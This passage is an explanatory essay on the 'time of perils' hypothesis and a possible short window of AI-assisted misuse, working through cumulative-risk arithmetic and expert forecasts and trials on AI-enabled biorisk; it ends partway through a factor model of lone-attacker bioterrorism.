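# The time of perils and the total risk of a temporary window of AI misuse

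## What is the time of perils, and how could AI misuse be part of it?

The time of perils is a supposed period of human history, beginning in the twentieth century, in which humanity runs an unusually high risk of destroying itself. The risk is of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Those who believe in the time of perils usually add that if people get through the next few centuries, the risk will drop and stay low. A newer claim describes a similar but much shorter period of danger from artificial intelligence. It holds that for some years, people who want to do harm will get more out of AI than the people who defend against them, and that a catastrophic attack is most likely during those years. Both claims describe a temporary danger, so they are easy to confuse.

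### From Sagan to Ord

The phrase "time of perils" comes from Carl Sagan, the American astronomer and broadcaster, who was on the team that first worked out that a nuclear war might cause a "nuclear winter". In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he imagined the same story on many planets. Life evolves, and eventually an intelligent species discovers laws of nature that let it save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations limit what anyone may do with that knowledge and get through the time of perils, while others perish. He wrote of humans that "we have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise."

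He also estimated that the critical moment would last a few centuries, and that a visitor who landed on Earth at a random time would have less than a 1 in 10 million chance of arriving during it. Since the planet is 4.5 billion years old, those odds imply a period of less than 450 years.

The British moral philosopher Derek Parfit had put forward a similar idea a decade earlier. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he called the next few centuries the most important in human history, and in *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", a dangerous and decisive period that humanity will survive if it acts wisely. The philosopher William MacAskill collected these remarks in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). He believes that Sagan influenced Parfit, and he notes that Parfit makes the claim in his books without arguing for it. In a 2015 talk, however,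 Parfit argued that the period before people settle other planets is the most dangerous, because after that an asteroid or a similar disaster can no longer reach everybody.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the idea its fullest treatment in *The Precipice* (2020). He starts from Sagan's gap between power and wisdom, which he thinks is widening and cannot keep widening for long. He expects that over the next few centuries humanity will either act to protect itself or, in all likelihood, lose its future. He dates the start of the period to the atomic bomb. Before it, the main threats to the species were natural ones such as asteroids, and the risk from them was low. After it, the risks people created for themselves were larger than the natural ones. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he compared the period to a walk along a narrow ledge and said he believed it was the most dangerous humanity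 would ever face. He puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

### The hypothesis, stated exactly

The time of perils hypothesis, as the philosopher David Thorstad defines it in *High risk, low reward*, is that existential risk will stay high for some centuries and then, if humanity survives them, fall to a low level. Thorstad doubts the hypothesis and thinks that much of the case for reducing existential risk depends on it. His model of it has three quantities: the length of the perilous period, *N* centuries; the constant high risk *r* in each of those centuries; and the much lower constant risk in every later century. He uses 20% a century as an illustration of high risk.

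Someone can accept parts of the time-of-perils hypothesis without holding it. They might agree that the present is dangerous but expect the danger to last as long as advanced technology does. They might expect risk to fall only slightly, or to fall a long way and then rise again after a thousand years because of some new invention. MacAskill explains that the hypothesis needs the word "unusually" because if risk is high and stays high, humanity probably has no very long future to protect, and if risk will be higher later, that later time may matter more than the present.

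The hypothesis is also conditional, so someone could accept it and still expect humanity not to make it through. At a 20% risk per century for five centuries, for example, the chance of getting through is only about one in three.

The time-of-perils hypothesis has weaker and stronger versions, and arguments often shift from one to another. The wiki entry *Time of perils* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that has hosted much of this debate, defines it simply as the view that existential risk is unusually high at present, which leaves open what follows. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, examined a far more demanding version, in which the main threat is a powerful AI that pursues its own goals, and the main way out is an equally powerful AI that does what people want and then keeps every other existential risk low for a very long time. The researchers broke this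 version into 18 premises and judged it reasonable to have a low degree of belief in the whole. Except where a narrower version is under discussion, "time-of-perils hypothesis" here means the view that existential risk is high now and will fall to a low level, and stay there, if humanity survives.

### The misuse window

Misuse here means harm that people cause on purpose with the help of AI. Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* presents it as part of Sagan's story. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he has a commercial stake in how people see AI. The essay came out on 26 January 2026, and Kahn (2026) covered it the next day in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. The essay's title comes from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived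 its "technological adolescence".

Amodei argues that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that one person seldom has both. Somebody who could make and release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a career and a good deal to lose. Exceptions have been rare, and even they did not cause the worst possible harm. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with skilled members, killed 14 people by releasing nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but it could not get a contagious agent. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable AI model would give the ability to people who so far have only the motive.

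In biology the attacker has a second advantage. A pathogen spreads on its own, while the defenders must detect it and then very quickly organise vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Amodei would bet against an attack happening the moment one becomes widely possible, but he worries about the risk "added up across millions of people and a few years of time".

For there to be a window of misuse, the danger must also decline after it rises, as defences catch up and attacks become less likely to succeed. Amodei is much more guarded about this decline than about the rise. He finds it "conceivable" that better technology will one day tip the balance towards the defender in biology, and he advises limited expectations until then. He is somewhat more hopeful about cyberattacks, since defence there might keep pace if people invest in it.

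Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, gives a firmer forecast of decline. In a comment reproduced in *Time of perils*, he predicts that cheap and ubiquitous detection, physical barriers and sterilisation will make civilisation immune to biological threats within a few centuries. On that timescale, the window of risk might stay open for a very long time.

The misuse-window claim is that attackers gain from AI before defences adapt, so the danger of AI-assisted catastrophe rises to a peak and then falls. The mechanism for the rise has been worked out, but the fall is so far mostly a hope about technology that people have yet to build and deploy, and "a few years" is a guess about when the danger will fall.

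The claim also fits some kinds of misuse better than others. Amodei treats the use of AI to seize power, by a government or a company, as a separate danger from terrorism and probably a greater one. A vaccine that arrives five years late still protects people from the next attack, but it is much less clear that anything arriving that late would dislodge a dictatorship that had used those years to entrench itself.

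### Why one claim can be true without the other

Suppose that by 2040 air filters, rapid vaccines and controls on dangerous materials have made AI-assisted pandemics close to impossible. The misuse window, or at least its biological part, would have closed, but nuclear arsenals would remain, as would the possibility of an AI with goals of its own or a weapon that nobody has thought of yet. Rethink Priorities reports that Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at roughly 10% from unaligned AI, and about 3% each from engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers. Removing all engineered pandemics from his one-in-six total, including those in which AI plays no part, would still leave a risk of around 14%.

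The time of perils could also end while AI misuse continues. If people built self-sustaining settlements on several planets, so that no single disaster could wipe out the species, existential risk might become very low and stay low. But on each of those planets, a small group with a capable AI model might still kill a few million people every generation.

The two dangers can influence each other. Amodei warns that an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state, in which case a country would have closed the misuse window by creating another danger. Rethink Priorities describes an optimistic view in which a well-behaved and very powerful AI deals with nearly all the threats together, so both periods end at about the same time. These are further claims about the world and need their own evidence. The time scales also differ, since a misuse window of ten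 years would be a small part of a perilous period that is supposed to last several centuries.

### Hazard, cumulative risk, and two ways of running a risk

The *yearly hazard*, *h*, is the chance that a given catastrophe happens in a particular year if it has not happened before. For example, an old boiler that survived previous winters might have a 5% chance of breaking down this winter. *Cumulative risk* is the chance that the catastrophe happens at least once over a period. If the boiler's hazard stays at 5%, its cumulative risk over ten winters is about 40%. Adding the ten hazards would give 50%, which is too high because the boiler can break down for the first time only once.

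People use "the risk" for both cumulative and yearly figures. Ord's one in six is cumulative, and spread evenly over the years to 2100 it corresponds to a hazard of about 0.2% a year. The hazard in a misuse window is by definition uneven, so a yearly figure means little without knowing which year it describes.

Risks also differ in where they come from, a distinction Nick Bostrom drew in *Superintelligence* (2014). A *state risk* comes from being in a dangerous condition, and it grows with the time spent there. In a house with faulty wiring, for example, each extra month is another month in which a fire can start. A *transition risk* (Bostrom's own term is "step risk") comes from making a change, and depends on how one makes it. Carrying a piano downstairs is dangerous, but leaving it upstairs for another week does not make the descent more dangerous. Fitch, who described the distinction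 to Ord, concluded that state risks call for speed and transition risks for care.

Misuse during a window looks mostly like a state risk. While the tools are available and the defences are weak, each year gives would-be attackers another year to try, which is why Amodei adds up the risk over people and years. The danger from a first very powerful AI with the wrong goals looks more like a transition risk. Nuclear weapons are harder to classify, because their invention was a single change but the danger has lasted as long as the arsenals have. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) analyse state risk and transition risk separately in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic study of technological progress and survival.

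### Catastrophes that end everything and catastrophes that do not

A *recoverable catastrophe* kills very many people but leaves civilisation able to recover, whereas an existential catastrophe makes recovery impossible. The difference is like that between losing a laptop whose files are backed up and losing one that held the only copy of a manuscript.

Extinction is the most obvious existential catastrophe, but Ord also counts a collapse so complete that the survivors remain foragers forever, and a global totalitarian regime that nobody can ever overthrow. Trammell and Aschenbrenner define the term more narrowly, as everyone dying or global welfare falling permanently to about zero.

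The philosophical argument depends on catastrophes of this kind because its stakes lie in the far future. Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. At today's population, the first would leave some 80 million people, who could rebuild, though it might take centuries. Parfit thought the second would be many times worse because it would also prevent all later lives. Sagan had already estimated in 1983 that some 500 trillion people would be yet to come if the population held steady for ten million years. By his reckoning, this made the stakes of extinction a million times greater than those of a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions.

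Estimates of AI misuse mostly concern attacks that would not be existential catastrophes. The attack that Amodei describes would cause casualties "potentially in the millions or more". An attack that killed a million people would be among the worst crimes in history, but it would kill about one person in eight thousand. Governments have good reason to want estimates of such attacks, whatever they think about the far future. Some evidence is also available, because analysts can study past attacks and epidemics and test how much an AI model helps a novice, whereas there is no record of existential catastrophes to study.

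It would therefore be a mistake to put a published figure for misuse straight into the argument about humanity's future. Rethink Priorities cite a forecasting tournament in which both subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) judged extinction from AI to be 10 to 100 times less likely than a catastrophe from AI. If that ratio held for misuse, a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe would correspond to a 0.01% to 0.1% yearly risk of extinction. However, the ratio is for AI as a whole and could be quite different for misuse alone.

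Some forms of misuse would count as existential under anyone's definition. Amodei discusses "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. Existing enzymes might be unable to break these organisms down, and in the worst case they could destroy all life on Earth. He thinks an AI far more capable than any at the time of his essay might help someone make such organisms. A permanent dictatorship that relied on AI would also count as existential, even without mass death.

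A recoverable catastrophe can also make an existential one more likely. Ord calls such things risk factors. His main example is war between great powers, and he guesses that ruling it out for the coming century would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk. A pandemic that killed fifty million people and left nuclear powers blaming one another for it would be recoverable, but it would raise the existential risk in the years that followed.

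## How much risk does a short window add up to?

Even a misuse window of a few years can carry a large share of the total danger if the hazard during it is high enough. A figure such as "1% a year" is hard to judge on its own, so this section calculates what such figures add up to over a whole window, and how the total changes if the hazard falls slowly or if nobody knows how high it is.

### From one year to many

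To get from a yearly hazard to a cumulative risk, follow the survivors. Imagine a thousand worlds that each run a 5% hazard. In the first year 50 of them suffer the catastrophe and 950 do not. In the second year the 5% applies only to those 950, so about 48 more drop out, and after ten years roughly 600 worlds are left. In general, if the hazard is *h*, a share 1 − *h* of the remaining worlds gets through each year, and a share (1 − h)^T gets through *T* years. The cumulative risk is the rest:

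cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − h)^T

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, uses the same formula with centuries in place of years. For five hazards and four lengths of window, it gives these totals:

| Yearly hazard | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| 1.5% | 4.4% | 7.3% | 14.0% | 26.1% |
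| 5% | 14.3% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |
| 10% | 27.1% | 41.0% | 65.1% | 87.8% |

Multiplying the annual hazard by the number of years overstates the risk, as it did for the boiler, by roughly half the square of the product. At 1% a year over ten years, the product is 10% and the true figure is 9.6%, a difference too small to matter when the 1% is itself a guess. At 1.5% over twenty years, the product is 30% and the true figure is 26%. At 10% over twenty years, the product is 200%, which is meaningless as a probability. Multiplying is good enough while the product is below about 10%.

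Risk adds up across people as well as years. If a million people each independently have a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the yearly hazard is about 1%.

If the hazard changes as time passes, a continuous version of the formula is easier to use. Divide a year into many short slices and let the chance of catastrophe in each slice be the current rate, *h(t)*, times the length of the slice. Multiplying the chances of surviving all the slices gives, in the limit, an exponential:

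cumulative risk = 1 − exp(−∫ h(t) dt)

The integral, or summed hazard, is the area under the curve of the hazard over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this area "cumulative risk", but it can be greater than 1, so it is not a probability. Yearly chances and continuous rates are nearly equal when the hazard is small. For example, a yearly chance of 1% corresponds to a continuous rate of 1.005%. They differ a little more at 10%, where a continuous rate gives a 63% risk over ten years and the yearly chance used in the table gives 65%.

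### Five years against a century

Ord's one in six risk of existential catastrophe from all sources over a hundred years corresponds to a constant hazard of about 0.18% a year. For AI misuse to carry the same total risk in only five years, its hazard would have to be about 3.6% a year, twenty times as high. At 1% a year, the five-year risk would be 4.9%, a little under a third of Ord's total.

The comparison is fair only between catastrophes of the same kind, and most estimates of misuse are for recoverable ones. Ord's number is also very uncertain. He wrote that each of his estimates for particular risks "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". If the same were true of the total, it would lie between 5.6% and 50%, and the matching five-year hazard between 1.1% and 13%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a forum post from 2020, questions whether anybody could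 know these risks even to within a factor of three. The post also notes that it is unclear whether Ord's one in ten for unaligned AI includes deliberate misuse.

Spreading one in six evenly over a hundred years simplifies the arithmetic, but the real danger may vary over time. Forecasts for several dates can be used to work out the hazard in each period. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) does this with a forecasting tournament that asked for the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. The median subject expert put the chance at 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. That means a 98.78% chance of reaching 2030 without such a pandemic and a 92% chance of reaching 2050 without one. Dividing 92% by 98.78% gives a 93% chance of getting through the two decades between, or a hazard of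 about 0.35% a year. The same method gives 0.18% a year before 2030 and 0.05% a year from 2050 to 2100.

These experts therefore put about two thirds of the summed hazard up to 2100 in the twenty years from 2030 to 2050. The average over the whole period is 0.14% a year, which hides this rise and fall. Clancy regards the pattern as weak evidence, because only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity and the changes were smaller than the spread of opinion. The superforecasters' estimates were almost flat, at 0.04%, 0.06% and 0.05%.

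### How the danger falls away

A misuse window would probably close gradually, as people installed defences in some countries before others. How the hazard declines can affect the total risk more than how high it was at the start.

Suppose the hazard starts at 2% a year and declines exponentially with a time scale of five years, meaning that every five years it falls to 37% of what it was. The area under this curve is 2% a year times five years, or 0.10, which gives a cumulative risk of 9.5% over all time. Five years at a constant 2% followed by no further risk would give the same total.

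Eubanks (2008) calls this equivalent length the "years at risk" in *Survival Strategies*, a paper about the conditions under which anything from a hard drive to a civilisation might last for ever. If each year's hazard is a fraction *b* of the previous year's, the years at risk are 1/(1 − b). If the hazard shrinks by a fifth each year, *b* is 0.8 and the entire future carries as much risk as five years at the first year's level.

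The hazard could instead start at the same 2% but decline as 2%/(1 + t/5), where *t* is years since the start. It falls to 1% after five years and 0.67% after ten. For the first few years this looks much like the exponential decline, but the long-run total is very different. The table also includes a third curve, 2%/(1 + t/5)².

| Cumulative risk after | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
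|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential decline | 6.1% | 8.3% | 9.4% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Decline as 2%/(1 + t/5) | 6.7% | 10.4% | 14.9% | 26.2% | 41.2% |
| Decline as 2%/(1 + t/5)² | 4.9% | 6.4% | 7.7% | 9.1% | 9.5% |

After five years, the exponential curve and the slower curve differ by about half a percentage point, but after a century the slower curve has accumulated nearly three times as much risk. The area under the slower curve grows with the logarithm of time, so the total risk would reach 50% after about 5,100 years and keep climbing towards certainty.

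A hazard can fall towards zero forever and still make catastrophe certain in the end. There is a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard summed over all time is finite, a condition that Trammell and Aschenbrenner state for the continuous case and Eubanks for yearly steps. The dividing line is a hazard that falls in proportion to 1/t, which has an infinite sum. A hazard that falls faster by any fixed power of t, such as 1/t^1.1, has a finite sum.

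Hazard curves on opposite sides of the line can look almost the same for a long time. If the hazard in the example fell as (1 + t/5) to the power −1.1, the cumulative risk would be 23% after a century, and with a power of −0.9 it would be 30%. Yet humanity would have a 37% chance of avoiding the catastrophe forever with the first power and no chance with the second.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology raises the hazard while safety measures lower it in proportion to the square of time. If the danger from technology grows more slowly than linearly with time, the summed hazard is finite. If it grows faster, the sum is infinite and survival is impossible, even with the same safety measures.

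Even a small risk rules out indefinite survival if it stays constant. Eubanks mentions the chance of a giant comet as one such risk. If a misuse window closed but left a residual risk of 0.01% a year from all causes, the cumulative risk would be 9.5% over a thousand years and 63% over ten thousand. In Thorstad's extreme case, the risk would have to be no more than one or two in a million per century for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving for a billion years. Models of indefinite survival usually leave out natural disasters. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do so, and cite an estimate that the natural risk is below 1 in 870,000 a year.

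A hazard can also grow. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilisation in which some number of people or groups have the means to end it, each with some yearly chance of using them. If a constant number of such actors gave the civilisation an even chance of lasting 600 years, 1% yearly growth in their number would shorten that to about 190 years. The number of people with access to a capable AI model could easily grow much faster than that, at least for a while, and the hazard from misuse could grow with it unless something else limits what they can do with the model.

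### When nobody knows the hazard

So far we have treated the hazard as a known number, but informed people disagree about it by a factor of ten or more. Averaging their estimates hides how this disagreement affects the total risk.

Suppose the true hazard is constant and equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% a year, expressed as a continuous rate. The risk over ten years is 1% in the first case and 63% in the second, so the overall risk is their average, about 32%. Averaging the hazards first, to get about 5% a year, and then calculating the ten-year risk from that average gives about 40%. This overstates the risk because the catastrophe can happen only once, and in the dangerous case it has often already happened before the later years. The error is small for very short windows. The two methods give nearly the same result over one year, and 20% and 22% over five years.

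Now suppose the ten years pass and nothing happens. The chance of this was 99% if the hazard was 0.1% and 37% if it was 10%. An observer who started with even odds on the two should now think the lower hazard is 73% likely, and their expected hazard falls from about 5% to 2.8%. The estimate falls because the observer has learned more about the hazard, which is itself unchanged because nobody has built better defences.

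The same thing happens in medicine. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* gives the example of a trial where half the patients carry an undiscovered genetic factor. Without the new treatment, carriers die at a constant rate of 0.5 and the others at a constant rate of 0.1. The death rate in the whole untreated group falls from 0.3 to about 0.15 over five units of time, although no patient's own risk has changed, because carriers die sooner and make up a smaller share of the survivors.

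Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, applies this reasoning to anything that seems to become more durable as it ages, such as a book that has stayed in print for centuries. He imagines a radioactive particle with an unknown half-life. Each year the particle survives, we should expect it to last longer, even though it has not changed. Ord calls this an "evidential" increase in robustness, as opposed to a causal one. The effect can appear even if the object is getting weaker. Ord shows that if the hazard rises as a power of time and only its scale is unknown, the expected future lifespan can still grow with age when the uncertainty is spread uniformly. If the hazard rises exponentially, as human mortality does in old age, the effect disappears.

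The slowly declining curve from the previous section, 2%/(1 + t/5), can arise in this way. It is the hazard a survivor should expect if the true hazard is constant but unknown and follows a particular, very lopsided gamma distribution with an average of 2% a year. Under that distribution, the hazard has about a 60% chance of being below 0.1% a year and a small chance of being many times the average. Gamma distributions are popular in this kind of work partly because, as *Information measures and design issues in the study of mortality deceleration* explains, survivors' individual risks also follow a gamma distribution. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used uncertain hazards to study impatience. In experiments, people discount delayed rewards as if the risk of losing them fell with time.

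Several years of powerful AI without a catastrophe are usually no better evidence that the window is closing than that the hazard was low from the start. Suppose someone is certain that the hazard began at 2% a year, and thinks it equally likely that it stayed there or declined exponentially with a time scale of five years. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 82% if the hazard stayed constant and 92% if it declined. Ten such years should therefore raise their probability of a decline from 50% to only 53%, and five should raise it to only 51%.

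Years without a catastrophe are evidence against very high hazards. If the hazard were 50% a year, the chance of getting through five years would be only 3%, so five quiet years would be strong evidence against an estimate that high. They would be only weak evidence for a hazard of 1% a year over one of 3%. Someone who initially thought those two equally likely would afterwards give the lower one a probability of about 52.5%.

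How far to update also depends heavily on the starting estimate. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that an unbroken run of *n* successes will end on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). After three years without an AI-assisted catastrophe, the rule gives a 20% chance of one in the fourth. Few people would accept that figure, because the rule starts by treating every annual risk from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Someone who started from historical evidence that mass-casualty attacks are rare would get a much lower answer from the same three years.

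One way to tell a falling hazard from an unknown constant one is to observe many cases more than once. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, studied this problem for AI systems working on long tasks. Several analysts had noticed that the systems' success rates decline with task length in a way that suggests the hazard of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao proved that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, even if each task has a constant or rising hazard. Repeated runs of each task can help to separate these explanations. If the system nearly always succeeds on some tasks and nearly always fails on others, much of the apparent decline in hazard comes from differences between the tasks.

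For existential catastrophe, we have only one Earth to observe. Investigators have more evidence on smaller attacks, because they can count attempts as well as successes and compare countries or industries over time. The cases they compare must be fairly independent. Zhao found that if runs in the same batch tend to succeed or fail together for some outside reason, the estimate is biased towards a rising hazard. Countries that rely on the same vaccines and face criminals using the same AI models would pose a similar problem. Analysts could also test the defences themselves, for example by measuring how quickly a city detects a simulated outbreak, which would be evidence of a causal change.

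### Catastrophes that can happen twice

An existential catastrophe can happen only once, so its total risk cannot exceed 100%. The 2017 model of a civilisation's lifetime stops at the first use of a civilisation-ending technology, so there are no repeated events to count. Attacks that kill a million people are recoverable and can happen more than once, which makes the number of attacks the natural measure.

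Here, multiplying the annual chance of such an attack by the number of years gives the expected number of attacks. If the chance is 5% every year, whatever happened before, the expected number over twenty years is one. The chance of at least one attack is 64%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. At 10% a year the expected number is two, so the 200% that made no sense as a probability makes sense as an expected number of attacks. The estimated harm is the expected number of attacks times the average number of deaths in each.

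Clancy does something similar for biological disasters that civilisation survives. He represents them by how much they raise an average person's chance of dying in a given year. A pandemic that has a 1% chance of happening each year and kills 2% of people would add 0.02 percentage points to that person's yearly chance of dying. He models the end of civilisation separately.

The chance of at least one attack doesn't fully show how much worse one window is than another. Over twenty years, doubling the annual hazard from 5% to 10% raises that chance from 64% to 88%, but it doubles the expected number of deaths. Governments planning hospitals or vaccine stocks would need to know the expected deaths as well.

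### Are the years independent?

The formula 1 − (1 − h)^T gives the total risk over T years if *h* is the chance of catastrophe in each year, given survival until then. Eubanks sets up his calculation this way. The formula then holds even if the years are not independent, contrary to what people often say, because conditional chances of survival can always be multiplied. The years would have to be independent only if *h* were the chance of catastrophe in a year regardless of what came before. The formula does assume that *h* is the same every year, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

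One reason is that the years may share a hidden cause. Suppose there is a 5% chance that some easily made pathogen could kill a large part of humanity, and that if it exists, somebody will certainly find and release it in the first year. The hazard in the first year is then 5%. If nothing happens that year, the pathogen does not exist and the hazard afterwards is zero. The total risk over ten years is therefore 5%, not the 40% that would result from an independent 5% hazard every year. The example with hazards of 0.1% and 10% lies between these extremes. In general, if the hazard is constant but unknown, using its average in every year overstates the total risk.

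Dependence can also work the other way. A group that fails one year may learn from it and try again the next with a better model. If the annual hazard rose from 1% to 2%, 3%, 4% and then 5%, the five-year risk would be 14%, almost three times what it would be if the hazard stayed at 1%. A near miss could instead frighten governments into acting, which would lower the hazard.

Clustering changes how recoverable attacks are spread over time without necessarily changing their average number. If attacks always came in pairs, because each one inspired an imitator, and the expected number over twenty years were one, the chance of any attack would be about 39%, compared with 64% if they came singly. Years without attacks would look safer than they were, and years with attacks would be worse.

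Independence also matters within a single year when an estimate of *h* relies on several defences working together. Eubanks imagines someone who protects data by adding one more hard drive every year. Each drive has a 50% chance of failing in any year, and the owner rebuilds the ones that fail. If the failures are independent, the data have a 29% chance of lasting for ever. If there is also some constant chance, however small, of one event destroying all the drives together, that chance falls to zero. Defences against misuse can also fail together. Three safeguards that each stop 90% of attacks would let through one attack in a thousand if they failed independently, but one in ten if the same attacks defeated all three.

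## How high is the yearly risk from AI misuse thought to be?

Nearly every published estimate of the yearly risk from AI misuse is for an epidemic that people start with AI's help. The central estimates run from about 0.15% to 1.5% a year. All of them are judgements, because there are no past attacks of this size to count. Williams notes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, that nobody suspects any person or group outside a government of having killed a thousand people with a biological weapon. One state, Japan, did so in China during the Second World War.

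### What experts expect in 2028

In the most detailed survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The participants then estimated it again, assuming that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, had reached various levels of ability.

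The median expert's estimate started at 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if LLMs matched the best of several teams of virologists at working out why virology experiments go wrong, or to 1.25% if AI instead let half of all non-experts make a live influenza virus. The second figure fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from tricking models out of their safety rules and the law made sellers of synthetic DNA check their customers and orders. According to a summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the generalists gave similar answers.

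| What the median expert assumed | Chance in 2028 | Total over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| AI matches the best virologists on the troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza | 1.25% | 11.8% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 3.9% |

The participants made forecasts only for 2028, so the last column assumes that the rate stays the same for ten years. On these figures, the safeguards would remove about 90% of the risk that AI adds.

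Most of the experts thought LLMs would reach such abilities between 2030 and 2040. The researchers then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to test existing models. They found that by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 could match a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test.

By their own estimates, the experts should then have put the risk for 2028 at 1.5%. Their 0.3% figure already allowed for the possibility that AI would pass the test early, but they thought this unlikely. For example, an expert who saw a 10% chance of AI passing early, a 1.5% risk if it did and a 0.17% risk if it didn't would put the overall risk at about 0.3%.

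A later survey suggests that few forecasters have made this jump. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after the o3 result had come out. The median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the question was slightly broader because it also counted epidemics that did $1 trillion of damage. These were different people, so no one necessarily changed their mind. Perhaps the people who imagined AI passing the test by 2026 also imagined much faster progress in general, with dangers that the test does not measure. Or perhaps passing a written test seemed less important once a model had done it.

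The median also doesn't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. A quarter of them put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. Over ten years, those risks amount to 0.05% and 9.6%. Someone who trusted all the forecasters equally would use their average. Given those quartiles, the average must be at least 0.33%, and it is probably well above that because a few very high answers raise an average without moving the median.

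Only part of this 0.3% risk comes from AI misuse. Parry and colleagues counted accidental laboratory leaks as well as deliberate releases, and an epidemic could count whether or not anyone had used AI to cause it. The forecasters did not say how much of the risk comes from misuse.

### What happened when novices tried

The troubleshooting test measures what a model knows. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial to try to find out whether that knowledge helps a beginner at a laboratory bench. It gave 153 novices eight weeks, laboratory materials and very little instruction. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several LLMs available in the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

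The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and getting cells to produce a virus that is not known to cause disease. In the group with LLMs, 5.2% of people completed all three, compared with 6.6% in the group with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

Those percentages come from only five successes among 76 people and four among 77. By a standard calculation, they are compatible with LLMs having lowered the success rate by as much as ten percentage points or raised it by as much as seven. The trial is therefore decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform beginners' abilities in eight weeks, but weak evidence about smaller effects.

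Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to predict them. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group to succeed. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 8% and 16%, but they too expected LLMs to help a lot.

So forecasters were too slow to expect AI to do well on a written test and too quick to expect it to help in a laboratory. Someone who looked only at the first error might conclude that experts generally underestimate the danger, while someone who looked only at the second might conclude that they generally exaggerate it.

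Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results and each other's answers. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk for 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which would lower the ten-year total from about 3% to 2%.

The forecasters also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial in 2026 gave a different result. If 25% of the LLM group succeeded and only 5% of the others, their median estimate of the risk would be 0.7% a year, or 6.8% over ten years. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3% a year. They expected lower success rates, with a median forecast for the LLM group of 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one.

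Nobody appears to have published such a repeat, and models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. Developers mostly report results from written tests, which are mixed. OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8% on ProtocolQA, a set of questions about faulty laboratory protocols, compared with 54% for experts. But the UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that models were better than people with PhDs at some kinds of troubleshooting. The 2025 trial is therefore not a reliable measure of how much models can help a novice now.

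### A lone attacker, factor by factor

Another way to estimate the yearly risk, besides asking people for the total, is to break an attack into steps. Righetti, who works at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, does this for one narrow threat in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). He models individuals or groups of up to five people, acting without direction from any organisation or state, who make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. He leaves out states, larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, and weapons such as anthrax, so he considers the result a lower bound for biological risk as a whole.

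He multiplies six factors. The first is the number of people with a given level of education who could also afford the equipment, which might cost $10,000 to $100,000. He estimates this number from American data on degrees and wealth, scaled up to the world.

The second is the share of them who could make a known virus in a proper laboratory if nobody interfered. The experts he interviewed disagreed strongly. Some doubted that even a trained biologist could do it outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could do it with online courses.

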